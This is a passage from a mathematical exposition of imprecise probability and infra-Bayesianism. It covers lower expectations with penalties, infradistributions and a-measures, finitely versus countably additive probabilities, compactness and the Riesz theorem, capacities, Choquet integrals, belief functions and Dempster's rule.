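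### Without homogeneity: expectation plus a penalty

Suppose we drop homogeneity, under which anyone who accepts a small bet must also accept it at any stake. We keep L(0) = 0, concavity, monotonicity (a gamble that pays at least as much in every state has at least as high a price), and L(f + c) = L(f) + c for every constant c.

Most of the proof still works. The surface that touches the graph above g still has nonnegative slopes, by monotonicity, and they still sum to 1, because adding a constant to g changes L by the same constant. But the step with f = 2g fails, so the surface need not pass through zero, and its value there, L(g) − p·g, can be positive. The formula with α still holds, except that α may now take values between zero and infinity.

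For example, suppose a person thinks a coin is fair but also considers a model in which heads has a probability of only 0.4, with a penalty of $100 attached to that second model. Her lower expectation is the smaller of the expected value at 0.5 and the expected value at 0.4 plus $100. If a bet wins $11 on heads for every $10 she risks, then for a stake of s dollars these two values are 0.05s and 100 − 0.16s. She accepts stakes up to $625 and refuses larger ones, and she would have to be paid $15,900 to risk $100,000. She would also accept a single $400 bet but refuse two of them on the same toss, so bets that she would accept separately may not be acceptable together.

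This removes the unwanted consequence of homogeneity, but it does not always give the right reason for her caution. If she knows that the coin is fair, she refuses the large bet because losing $100,000 would ruin her, not because she doubts the coin. A curved utility function describes the harm of such a loss better than a penalty on probabilities does. The penalty suits someone who trusts her model enough for small stakes but not for large ones.

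Mathematical finance uses the same functions with the sign reversed. A convex risk measure ρ gives the capital someone must add to a financial position to make it acceptable. *Good deal bounds with convex constraints* (2015) lists its main axioms: a better position needs no more capital, adding r in cash reduces the requirement by r, and a mixture of positions needs no more capital than the weighted average of their separate requirements. The function −ρ is then a lower expectation without homogeneity. *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets* (2016) interprets the penalty as expressing how seriously one takes each probability model. Adding homogeneity gives the coherent risk measures that Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999, and these correspond to convex sets of distributions.

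Economists use the expectation-plus-penalty formula too, with utilities as payoffs, and call the preferences it represents variational preferences.

Several penalties can produce the same L, just as several sets of distributions can have the same lower expectations. In the coin example, we could exclude every probability between 0.4 and 0.5 with an infinite penalty, or give 0.45 a penalty of $50, halfway between $100 and zero, without changing any price. *Robust utility maximization for Lévy processes* (2012) defines the minimal penalty, which is no greater than any other that represents the same risk measure. The formula for α computes this penalty. For a coherent risk measure, as *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) points out, the minimal penalty corresponds to the largest possible set of distributions. Choosing the minimal penalty is thus analogous to taking the closed convex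 hull of a set.

### Without added constants: a-measures

If we also drop the condition on adding constants, h is only required to be monotone and concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The surface that touches its graph above g still has nonnegative slopes, but they need not sum to 1. We write λ for their sum and b for the surface's value at the constant 0. Since the surface never lies below the graph, its value at the constant 0 is at least h(0), so b ≥ 0, and its value at the constant 1 is at least h(1), so λ + b ≥ 1.

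Each such surface is an a-measure, with the slopes as its measure and b as its constant. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, and give it the value

λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution takes the lowest of these values over a set of a-measures.

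Appel and Kosoy's original definition applies to continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, a range that suits rescaled utilities. Under this restriction, an evaluator can contain negative mass and still give every function a nonnegative value. For a coin toss, a mass of −1 on tails and a constant of 1 give f the value 1 − f(tails), which is never negative because f never exceeds 1. A signed measure paired with a constant at least as large as its total negative mass is called an **sa-measure**. By the same reasoning, every sa-measure gives every permitted f a nonnegative value.

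If we add an sa-measure to a member of a set, the sum has at least as high a value for every permitted f, so including it in the set leaves every minimum unchanged. The **upper completion** of a set includes all such sums. For a closed convex set, it is the largest set with the same minimums, so two closed convex sets describe the same h exactly when their upper completions are equal. This meets the founding post's requirement that hypotheses with the same effect on behaviour count as one. The **minimal points** of a set are the points we cannot reach by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another point of the set, and they alone determine h.

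An **infradistribution** is a set of sa-measures that is nonempty, closed, convex and upper complete, whose minimal points are all a-measures, and whose lowest values for the constants 0 and 1 are 0 and 1 respectively. It must also satisfy a continuity condition, for which an upper limit on λ among the minimal points is sufficient. If a set meets every condition except the one on 0 and 1, we can usually rescale it as we would a utility function. For example, if we halve the measure of a fair coin and add a constant of 0.3, the lowest values for the constants 0 and 1 become 0.3 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.5 recovers the fair coin. Rescaling fails only if the constants 0 and 1 have the same lowest value, in which case the payoff makes no difference in the worst case.

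Appel and Kosoy later switched to all bounded continuous functions, including negative ones. For any nonzero measure, however large the constant added to it, some of these functions have a negative value, so the upper completion now only needs to raise the constant. The set therefore no longer includes signed measures, and all its members are a-measures.

### Matching the function with the set

In this later version, conditions on h correspond to conditions on the minimal points (λμ, b). Every infradistribution satisfies the conditions in the first four rows of the table, and the other rows define special kinds of infradistribution.

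| Name | Condition on h | Condition on the set |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | f ≥ g implies h(f) ≥ h(g) | every measure is nonnegative |
| Concave | h of an average is at least the average of h | the set is convex |
| Normalised | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 | the least b is 0 and the least λ + b is 1 |
| Lipschitz | changing f by at most ε changes h(f) by at most Cε | λ ≤ C at every minimal point |
| Homogeneous | h(sf) = s h(f) for s ≥ 0 | b = 0 at every minimal point |
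| Constant-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 at every minimal point |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + sf) = 1 − s + s h(1 + f) for s ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 at every minimal point |
| Crisp | h(c + sf) = c + s h(f) for s ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 at every minimal point |
| Sharp | h(f) is the lowest value of f on a fixed compact set C | the minimal points are all the distributions on C |

A **crisp** infradistribution is a credal set, and its h is a coherent lower expectation. On a finite space, every credal set is a crisp infradistribution. An infradistribution is crisp if it meets any two of the homogeneous, constant-additive and cohomogeneous conditions, since any two of the equations b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third. A sharp infradistribution is a crisp one whose credal set contains every probability distribution supported on a set C of states. If C is the whole space, this is the vacuous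 credal set.

The coin example from the discussion of prices, h(f) = min(2f(heads), 1), has none of the last five properties. Its two a-measures have λ = 2, b = 0 and λ = 0, b = 1. If we replace the second with an ordinary fair coin, every constant is zero and h becomes homogeneous:

h(f) = min(2f(heads), ½f(heads) + ½f(tails)).

This is still not crisp, because one of the measures has total mass 2. The lower expectation is 1 for the constant 1 but −2 for the constant −1. So a set of measures with unequal masses can satisfy the normalisation without behaving like a set of probabilities.

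The word "crisp" alludes to fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees. A crisp infradistribution makes an all-or-nothing promise: if the true distribution p is in the set, then the expected value of f is at least h(f), and if p is outside, nothing follows. For a constant-additive infradistribution, the definition of α gives a graded promise,

E_p[f] ≥ h(f) − α(p),

which weakens as the penalty grows. In a homogeneous one with a minimal point λp, the corresponding bound is E_p[f] ≥ h(f)/λ. A hypothesis of these kinds can thus say something useful about distributions that it does not fully endorse, which a credal set cannot do.

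The correspondence also gives two ways of combining hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a classical mixture, which averages members of the sets with fixed weights, from a Knightian mixture, which takes the union of the sets. In terms of h, a classical mixture averages the hypotheses' values, and a Knightian mixture takes the lowest. Suppose one hypothesis gives red a probability of 1/4 and another gives it 3/4. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $50 under an even classical mixture and $25 under a Knightian mixture.

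To represent such a set on a computer, Aryal and colleagues store only the minimal points that are not weighted averages of other minimal points. These points are like a polygon's corners, and the minimum always occurs at one of them. The three-outcome credal set needs three such points, each with λ = 1 and b = 0, and the coin with h(f) = min(2f(heads), 1) needs only its two a-measures.

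## Does it matter whether the probabilities are countably additive?

A probability is **finitely additive** if the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever they cannot both occur. It is **countably additive** if the same rule also holds for an infinite sequence of events, no two of which can occur together. The distinction matters only when there are infinitely many states. Textbook probability theory requires countable additivity. Walley's theory requires only finite additivity, while infra-Bayesian work uses countably additive measures and restricts the gambles instead.

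### Why Walley needs only finite additivity

Coherence constrains only finitely many gambles at a time, so it does not require the probability of a countable union of disjoint events to equal the sum of their probabilities. Miranda explains that if a person's buying and selling prices agree for every bounded gamble, then her prices for bets on events form a finitely additive probability on all subsets of the state space, and her price for any other gamble is its expected value under that probability.

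Countable additivity would also make it awkward to price every bounded gamble. Length is a countably additive probability on the interval from 0 to 1, but some subsets are too irregular to have a length, and a countably additive extension to every subset may not exist. Finitely additive extensions always exist, and natural extension gives an irregular set the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. This equals the greatest length of any measurable set inside it.

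### A lamp that lights on no particular day

Suppose a lamp will light for the first time on day 1, 2, 3 or some later day, and a person prices each gamble f at the lower limit of its payoffs,

L(f) = the limit, as N grows, of the infimum of f(n) over all n ≥ N.

This L satisfies the three axioms of coherence, just as a minimum does. A bet on any finite set of days has buying and selling prices of 0, since its payoff is 0 from some day onwards. A bet that the lamp lights after day 1,000,000 is worth 1. She will pay nothing for a bet that it lights on an even day, and will not sell that bet for less than 1.

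Let p be any member of M(L), that is, a probability whose expected values are never below L. The selling price of a bet on a finite set of days is 0, and p cannot give the set more than that, so p gives every finite set probability 0. If p were countably additive, the probabilities of the single days would add up to the probability that the lamp ever lights, which would then be 0. But p gives the set of all days probability 1. Every member of M(L) is therefore finitely additive but not countably additive. The person is certain that the lamp will light, but for any given date, she is also certain that it will not light by then.

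No one can give an explicit formula for any of these probabilities. The proof that they exist uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which in this setting depends on a form of the axiom of choice. Some of them give every set of days a probability of either 0 or 1, so each of these must give probability 1 to either the even days or the odd days, with no rule to determine which.

An opponent who may trade infinitely many bets can guarantee that this person loses. She will sell a bet on any single day for any positive price, so he buys the bet on day 1 for 1/4, the bet on day 2 for 1/8, the bet on day 3 for 1/16, and so on. She receives 1/2 in total. Exactly one bet then pays 1, so she loses 1/2 whichever day it is. No finite number of these sales guarantees a loss, because the lamp may light on a day for which she has sold no bet. The argument for countable additivity therefore depends on the assumption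 that someone who accepts each of infinitely many bets must accept them all together. This assumption is already hard to justify for two bets, and Walley's theory does not need the infinite version. However, his theory lets her value a gamble at 1 even if it pays 1 − 1/n when the lamp lights on day n, and so always pays less than 1.

### Adding a state in which the lamp never lights

Now add a state ∞, in which the lamp never lights. To define distances, place day n at the point 1/n on the number line and ∞ at 0, so that later and later days approach ∞. A gamble is continuous on this enlarged space exactly when its payoffs f(n) converge to f(∞). For such a gamble the lower limit is simply the limit, and therefore

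L(f) = f(∞).

This is the expected value under the point mass at ∞, which is countably additive. The buying and selling prices now agree for every gamble that remains.

The person's prices became precise because we dropped the gambles on which they were imprecise, not because she learned anything. For example, the bet on even days alternates between 0 and 1, so it has no limit and no payoff at ∞ can make it continuous. Every member of M(L) gives a convergent gamble the same expected value, its limit, and so does the belief that the lamp is certain never to light. A bet that the lamp lights eventually would distinguish that belief from the members of M(L), but it pays 1 on every day and 0 at ∞, so it is not continuous either.

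We could keep the bet on even days by adding two limit points, one approached by the even days and one by the odd days. A continuous gamble then has a separate limit along each, L gives the smaller limit, and the credal set contains all mixtures of the point masses at the two limit points. Adding more points makes more gambles continuous, and the Stone–Čech compactification adds enough to include every bounded gamble on the days. Each finitely additive probability on the days then corresponds to a countably additive one on the larger space.

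### The Riesz representation theorem

The lamp example is one case of a general result about compact metric spaces. A metric space is **compact** if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The days alone are not compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no such subsequence. Adding the point ∞ makes the space compact.

The **Riesz representation theorem** concerns linear functionals on the continuous functions on such a space. If a functional never assigns a negative value to a nonnegative function, and assigns the value 1 to the constant function 1, then it is the expected value under exactly one countably additive probability on the Borel sets. These are the events one can build from open sets by complements and countable unions.

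The gambles g_N, which pay 0 up to day N and 1 afterwards, show why compactness matters. On the days alone, they decrease to 0 in every state as N grows. Their expected values under a countably additive probability would also have to fall to 0, but L assigns each of them the value 1. Once we add ∞, every g_N pays 1 there, so the gambles no longer decrease to 0 everywhere. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to 0 at every point of a compact space do so uniformly, so their largest values also fall to 0. Any functional of the kind described must then assign them values that fall to 0, as countable additivity requires.

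The lower envelope theorem now extends from finite spaces to compact metric spaces. Every coherent lower expectation defined for all continuous gambles on such a space is the lower expectation of exactly one closed convex set of countably additive distributions. "Closed" here means closed under **weak convergence**, where distributions p₁, p₂, … converge weakly to p if the expected value of every continuous gamble under pₖ converges to its expected value under p.

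### Why some distribution attains the minimum

The distributions on a compact metric space form a compact space under weak convergence. To prove this, we use a countable list of continuous functions whose members approximate every continuous function as closely as we like. Any sequence of distributions has a subsequence along which the expected value of the first function on the list converges. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the expected value of the second function also converges, and so on. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives one subsequence along which all the expected values converge. The limits define a linear functional on the continuous functions, and by the Riesz theorem this functional is the expected value under some distribution.

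A credal set K therefore always has a worst member for a continuous gamble f. Some sequence in K has expected values of f that approach the infimum over K. A subsequence converges weakly to a limit, which belongs to K because K is closed, and the expected value of f under that limit equals the infimum.

This argument fails if the only outcomes are the finite days, without ∞. If K contains every countably additive distribution on those days, every member of K gives a positive expected value to a gamble that pays 1/n on day n. The infimum of these expected values is 0, so no member of K attains it. Walley's theory restores the minimum by admitting finitely additive probabilities, since some members of M(L) give this gamble an expected value of 0. The other remedy is to add ∞ as an outcome where the gamble pays 0, so that the point mass at ∞ attains the minimum.

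### What discontinuous gambles lose

Allowing only continuous gambles rules out many simple bets. For example, if a bet pays 1 when a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, its payoff jumps at 1/2, so one has to replace it with a gamble whose payoff falls steeply but continuously near 1/2.

Closing a set of distributions can change the lower expectation of a discontinuous gamble, which never happens with finitely many states. For example, if the set contains every distribution on the days plus ∞ that gives ∞ probability 0, a bet that the lamp eventually lights has a lower expectation of 1. The point masses on days 1, 2, 3, … converge weakly to the point mass on ∞, so closing the set adds it, and the lower expectation drops to 0.

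Even a closed credal set may have no worst member for a discontinuous gamble. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) show in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* that the probability of a closed event always attains a maximum over a compact credal set but may not attain a minimum. For example, let pₙ give probability 1/(n + 1) to ∞ and the rest to day n, and let K be the smallest credal set that contains all the pₙ. The pₙ converge to the point mass on ∞, so K contains that point mass, and the upper probability that the lamp never lights is 1. The lower probability is 0, but no member of K attains it, because every member gives ∞ a positive probability. An agent can still use such lower bounds to compare policies, but proofs that begin by selecting the worst distribution no longer work.

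### Infinite histories

The restriction to continuous gambles is mild for the agents in infra-Bayesian work. Such an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation, and a complete history is an infinite sequence of these pairs. The distance between two histories is γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and t is the first time they differ.

If there are finitely many actions and observations, this space is compact. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many must begin with the same action-observation pair, because only finitely many pairs are possible. Infinitely many of those must also share the second pair, and so on. We can therefore choose a subsequence whose histories agree on longer and longer initial segments, and this subsequence converges to an infinite history.

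A gamble on histories is continuous if the distant future makes little difference to it. Discounted reward is continuous. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, everything after the first 100 steps accounts for less than 0.003% of the greatest possible total. An event settled by a fixed time, such as "the lamp lights within 1,000 steps", also has a continuous indicator, so an agent can condition on any finite history. The indicator of "the lamp lights eventually" is not continuous, and neither is long-run average reward, since both can depend heavily on what happens after any given time.

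Two distributions are also close in the weak sense if they agree on the first million steps and diverge only later. The same two distributions can be as far apart as possible in total variation distance, which measures the largest disagreement about any event. A learner with finite experience can hope to come close to the truth in the weak sense.

### Spaces that are not compact

The early infra-Bayesian posts assume a compact metric space and continuous payoffs. Compactness also helps to prove that optimal policies exist. Appel and Kosoy considered admitting all bounded measurable functions, which would include the indicators of all Borel events. This would have required finitely additive measures, and they decided to extend the theory to **Polish spaces** instead. A Polish space contains a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space. It also has a

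distance under which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The natural numbers and the real line are Polish spaces that are not compact.

On these spaces an infradistribution h must also have compact almost-support, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set such that changing a function outside it by at most d changes the function's value under h by at most εd. A single countably additive distribution always satisfies this condition, but complete ignorance about the day on which the lamp lights does not. For any N, a bet that the lamp lights by day N has a lower expectation of 0, and changing its payoff to 1 on all later days raises the lower expectation to 1. The vacuous credal set is therefore an infradistribution on the days plus ∞ but not on the days alone.

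The lower-limit functional later revealed a mistake in the extended theory's original proof of the duality between functionals and sets. The functional is monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, but on the days alone no set of a-measures produces it, because a-measures are countably additive. The proof had used the wrong notion of convergence for spaces that are not compact.

The correction adds a continuity condition on h. If functions decrease at every point to a continuous function f, their values under h must decrease to h(f). The lower limit violates this condition on the gambles g_N. A matching condition for increasing functions keeps the set of a-measures nearly compact. Complete ignorance about the days satisfies the first condition but not the second. Both conditions follow from requiring h to be continuous when functions count as close if they share a common bound and are uniformly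 close on every compact set. On a compact space, the old and new notions of convergence are the same, so the correction leaves the original setting unchanged. The author did not publish the 115 pages of proofs with the results, but made them available on request.

### Computing with approximations

Edalat and colleagues study the same continuity questions using domain theory, the mathematics of computing with partial information. They treat the compact credal sets on a compact metric space as states of information, where a smaller set carries more information.

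They also allow for partial information about events. An event is a pair of disjoint open sets, O₁ where it definitely occurs and O₂ where it definitely does not, and the points in neither set remain undecided. A credal set K gives the event the interval

[min p(O₁), 1 − min p(O₂)],

where each minimum is over all p in K. For the three-corner set with states a, b and c, the event "b or c" has O₁ = {b, c} and O₂ = {a}, whose minimum probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so its interval is [0.4, 0.8].

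The lamp example shows why the event needs two open sets. Let K contain only the point mass on ∞. "The lamp lights by day 10" and its complement are both open, and the interval is [0, 0]. "The lamp lights eventually" is open, but its complement, the single state ∞, is not. The largest possible O₂ is therefore empty, and the interval is [0, 1], even though K gives the event probability 0. The wide interval reflects the fact that someone watching the lamp may see it light, but no finite wait can confirm that it never will.

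The main result is that the map from credal sets and events to intervals is Scott-continuous. As the descriptions of the credal set and the event become more precise, the interval never widens, and it converges to the interval for the exact descriptions. A program can therefore work with finite approximations and report valid bounds at every stage. The spaces also have countable bases of open sets, so one can enumerate the computable open sets and the computable functions on them. This provides a basis for computation but no estimate of running time. Edalat and colleagues leave to future work inference algorithms for networks of credal sets and the extension to sequential decisions. Their intervals also bound only the probabilities of events, whereas an agent that compares policies needs lower expectations of gambles with many possible payoffs.

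## Which credal sets can be recovered from the probabilities of events?

The probabilities of events determine an ordinary distribution, and therefore the expected value of every gamble. A credal set gives each event a **lower probability**, which is the lowest probability that any member of the set assigns to it. As Miranda's survey explains, these lower probabilities usually don't determine the lower expectations of other gambles, which is why Walley's theory starts from gambles rather than events.

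### What event bounds leave out

Suppose there are three outcomes, and let the credal set be the line segment from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Every distribution on the segment makes outcomes 2 and 3 equally likely. The lower probabilities are 0.2 for each single outcome, 0.6 for "1 or 2", 0.6 for "1 or 3" and 0.4 for "2 or 3". The distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) satisfies all these bounds, but it makes outcome 3 twice as likely as outcome 2. The distributions that satisfy all the bounds form a parallelogram whose corners are the two ends of the segment, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A gamble that pays 1 on outcome 2 and costs 1 on outcome 3 has a lower expectation of 0 on the segment and −0.2 on the parallelogram.

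With three outcomes, the complement of any pair is a single outcome, so event bounds can only set a minimum and a maximum for the probability of each outcome. In the triangle of distributions, these bounds are lines parallel to the edges. We can therefore recover a polygon or a line segment only if all its sides are parallel to edges of the triangle. This is true of the soup-can hexagon and the segment for Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls, but not of the segment above. A disc inside the triangle cannot be recovered either, because no finite number of straight lines can reproduce its boundary.

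This limitation affects some natural hypotheses. In Kosoy's traffic-light example, each hypothesis fixes the average number of leisure trips. Many probability distributions over the number of trips have the same average, so bounds on the probabilities of events generally can't express the hypothesis.

### Capacities and their cores

A **capacity** v assigns a number to every event. It gives 0 to the empty event and 1 to the whole space, and it never gives a larger event a smaller number. The **core** of v is the set of distributions p with p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. The lower probabilities of any credal set form a capacity. Several credal sets can share the same capacity, and its core is the largest of them. Taking the core therefore recovers a credal set only if the set already contains every distribution consistent with its lower probabilities.

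Capacities need not be coherent. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives an example that assigns 0.6 to each of two outcomes. It incurs a sure loss, so its core is empty. Another of Miranda's examples assigns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to three outcomes and 0.6 to every pair. Its core is not empty, but every member gives the first outcome a probability of at least 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 that the capacity assigns.

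### The Choquet integral

The **Choquet integral** prices a gamble using only the capacity's values for events. It splits the gamble into a sure payment and a stack of bets. Let the payoffs of f be a₁ > a₂ > … > a_N, and let Aₙ be the event that f pays at least aₙ. The integral is

C(f) = a_N + (a₁ − a₂)v(A₁) + (a₂ − a₃)v(A₂) + … + (a_{N−1} − a_N)v(A_{N−1}).

For the three-corner set with states a, b and c, the gamble (0, 1, 3) is a bet of 1 on "b or c" plus a bet of 2 on c. The lower probabilities of these events are 0.4 and 0.1, so the integral is 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, which equals the lower expectation.

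The expected value of f under a distribution in the core is never less than C(f), since the distribution gives each Aₙ a probability of at least v(Aₙ). For the two to be equal, a single distribution has to give all the events Aₙ their lowest probabilities at once. A condition called **2-monotonicity** guarantees that one exists:

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

Economists call 2-monotone capacities convex. Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986) proves that if v is 2-monotone, the Choquet integral of every gamble equals the gamble's lowest expected value over the core of v.

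With finitely many states the proof is short. List the states ω₁, ω₂, … from the highest payoff to the lowest, let S_k contain the first k of them, and let p(ω_k) = v(S_k) − v(S_{k−1}). These numbers are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the expected value of f under p is C(f). It remains to show that p is in the core. Take any nonempty event A, and let ω_k be its last state on the list. The union of A and S_{k−1} is S_k, and their intersection is A without ω_k. By 2-monotonicity,

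p(ω_k) ≥ v(A) − v(A without ω_k).

If we remove the states of A one at a time in this way and add up the inequalities, we get p(A) ≥ v(A).

The proof also gives the corners of the core, because each ordering of the states produces one. The six orderings of the soup can's outcomes give the hexagon's six corners. In the three-corner set, whichever state comes last gets the free 0.4, so the six orderings give only three different corners.

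Without 2-monotonicity, the Choquet integral of a gamble can be lower than its smallest expected value. In an example from Miranda's lecture, the capacity consists of the lower probabilities of two distributions on four outcomes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It assigns 0.5 to "1 or 3", 0.5 to "2 or 3", 0.75 to "1, 2 or 3" and 0 to outcome 3. 2-monotonicity requires the last two values to add up to at least as much as the first two, but they add up to 0.75 rather than 1. Bets on "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" together make up the gamble (1, 1, 2, 0), which has an expected value of 1 under both distributions but a Choquet integral of 0.75. A person who used the integral as a price would value each bet at 0.5 but the two together at 0.75, which violates superadditivity. Alfonsi (2015), in *A simple proof for the convexity of the Choquet integral*, proves the matching result for upper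 probabilities, where the inequalities are reversed. He adds that on finite spaces the integral is the Lovász extension, which is used in optimisation and machine learning.

Whether event bounds determine a credal set and whether the Choquet integral gives its lower expectations are separate questions. The four-outcome bounds require "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" each to have a probability of exactly 0.5. Only the distributions on the segment between Miranda's two satisfy all the bounds, so we can recover the segment from them. However, we need linear programming rather than the Choquet integral to find its lower expectations. For the three-outcome segment, the capacity is 2-monotone, as every coherent capacity on three outcomes is, but the integral gives the lower expectations of the parallelogram rather than those of the segment. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) point out both possibilities in *Maxmin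 Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*.

### Mass on sets

A **Dempster–Shafer belief function** is a capacity that comes from evidence about sets of states. We assign a nonnegative mass to each nonempty set of states, with the masses summing to 1. The belief in an event A is the total mass of the subsets of A, and its **plausibility** is the total mass of the sets that overlap A.

Suppose a sensor reports the state correctly, but 40% of its messages are unreadable. It reports a with probability 0.2, b with 0.3 and c with 0.1, and the remaining mass of 0.4 goes to the whole space. The event "b or c" has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.8. The core contains every distribution we can get by dividing the 0.4 among the three states, so it is the three-corner set again.

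Belief functions are always 2-monotone, and their Choquet integrals have a simple form. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, describe the integral as an average of minima. For each set, take the worst payoff in the set and multiply it by the set's mass. For (0, 1, 3) this gives

0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The parallelogram also comes from a belief function, one that assigns mass 0.2 to each single outcome, to {1, 2} and to {1, 3}. Distributions in the parallelogram can split the masses of the two pairs independently, whereas in the original segment, outcome 1 must receive the same share of each.

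Any capacity on a finite space has a unique set of masses that reproduces it, and the capacity is a belief function exactly when none of those masses are negative. In the table, distributions and possibility measures are special kinds of belief function, and belief functions are special kinds of 2-monotone capacity.

| Model | Where the mass goes | Example on three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | single outcomes | 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three outcomes |
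| Possibility measure | nested sets | 0.5 on {1}, 0.3 on {1, 2}, 0.2 on {1, 2, 3} |
| Belief function | any sets | 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on single outcomes, 0.4 on {1, 2, 3} |
| 2-monotone capacity | any sets, with some masses possibly negative | 0.2 on each outcome and each pair, −0.2 on {1, 2, 3} |

A **possibility measure** gives "A or B" the larger of its values for A and B. It is the plausibility function of a belief function whose sets are nested. In the table's example, outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so "2 or 3" has possibility 0.5.

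**Probability intervals** set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each single outcome. Miranda reports that coherent intervals always produce a 2-monotone capacity. This capacity need not be a belief function. The table's last row is a counterexample, produced by giving every outcome the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. Conversely, some belief functions cannot be represented by probability intervals. With four outcomes, a mass of 0.5 on {1, 2} and 0.5 on {3, 4} fixes the probability of "1 or 2" at 0.5. The corresponding intervals only limit each outcome to at most 0.5, so "1 or 2" could have any probability from 0 to 1.

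### Two ways to relax expected utility

Economists built one theory of choice on capacities and another on credal sets. Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utility. This rule is consistent with the usual choices for Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls. Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* uses a capacity that gives 1/3 to red, 0 to each of the other two colours, 2/3 to those two together and 1/3 to red combined with either one.

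Both theories weaken the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires a person who prefers f to g to keep that preference when both are mixed with any third act h in the same proportions. Schmeidler requires this only when the three acts are **comonotonic**, meaning that no two of them rank any pair of states in opposite orders. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only when h has the same value in every state, and they add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply that the person maximises the lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, her preferences determine this set uniquely.

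The three-outcome segment shows how the theories differ. Under the maximin rule, a bet on outcome 2 is worth 0.2, the same as a sure 0.2. Mixing each of them half and half with a bet on "1 or 2" makes their values differ. The mixture with the bet on outcome 2 is worth 0.5, because its expected value is 0.5 everywhere on the segment, while the mixture with the sure payment is worth 0.4. All the acts are comonotonic, so Schmeidler's axiom requires the two mixtures to be worth the same. But preferring the first mixture is reasonable if outcomes 2 and 3 are known to be equally likely. The bet on outcome 2 does worst when outcome 1 is most probable, and the bet on "1 or 2" does worst when outcome 1 is least probable, so each bet protects against the other's worst case.

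Choquet expected utility also allows preferences that maximin rules out. Someone who assigns 0.6 to red and 0.6 to black in Ellsberg's urn II prefers a bet on either color to a bet on a fair coin. She likes ambiguity, and no credal set reproduces her choices under the maximin rule. The two theories coincide when the capacity is 2-monotone and the credal set is its core.

### Dempster's rule and conditioning

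Glenn Shafer interpreted a belief function as a summary of evidence, and **Dempster's rule of combination** merges two belief functions that rest on independent evidence. It multiplies the mass of each set in one by the mass of each set in the other, and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets. When the intersection is empty, the sources conflict, and the rule discards the product. It then rescales the remaining products to sum to 1. Learning that an event B has occurred means combining the belief function with another that puts mass 1 on B. The new plausibility of A is then the old plausibility of "A and B" divided by that of B.

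Conditioning a credal set means applying Bayes' rule to each distribution and taking the lowest and highest results, which is a different operation from Dempster's rule. Ellsberg's urn corresponds to a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set {blue, yellow}. If a person learns that the ball is not yellow, Dempster's rule moves the 2/3 to blue, which leaves red with a probability of exactly 1/3. Bayes' rule gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1 depending on b, the original probability of blue.

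Dempster's answer would be correct if someone had painted all the yellow balls blue before the draw. If someone instead looked at the ball after the draw and reported that it was not yellow, the correct answer depends on how many blue balls there were. Philippe Smets, who defended belief functions, wrote in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (1990) that anyone who assumes an underlying probability distribution has to justify why the new information leaves the original masses unchanged.

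Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern objected to Dempster's conditioning with the puzzle of the three prisoners, according to *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021). One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will go free. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not go free. The guard tells the truth, but A does not know how the guard chooses between the other two names if A is to go free. By Dempster's rule, A's probability of release rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. He would therefore sell a bet on his release for slightly more than 1/3 before asking and buy it back for almost 1/2 afterwards, at a certain loss. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) also finds that the rule can lead to sure loss. If A instead conditions every distribution by Bayes' rule, he gets an interval from 0 to 1/2, which still contains 1/3.

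A separate objection to combining evidence by this rule is that it can make a coin seem more biased than either source suggests, and *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule for this reason. For example, if two sources each give heads 0.7 and tails 0.3, the rule gives heads 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. This is right if two independent witnesses, each correct 70% of the time, both say that a fair coin landed heads, but wrong if two researchers have each estimated the coin's bias at 0.7, since their agreement is no reason to think that the bias is greater.

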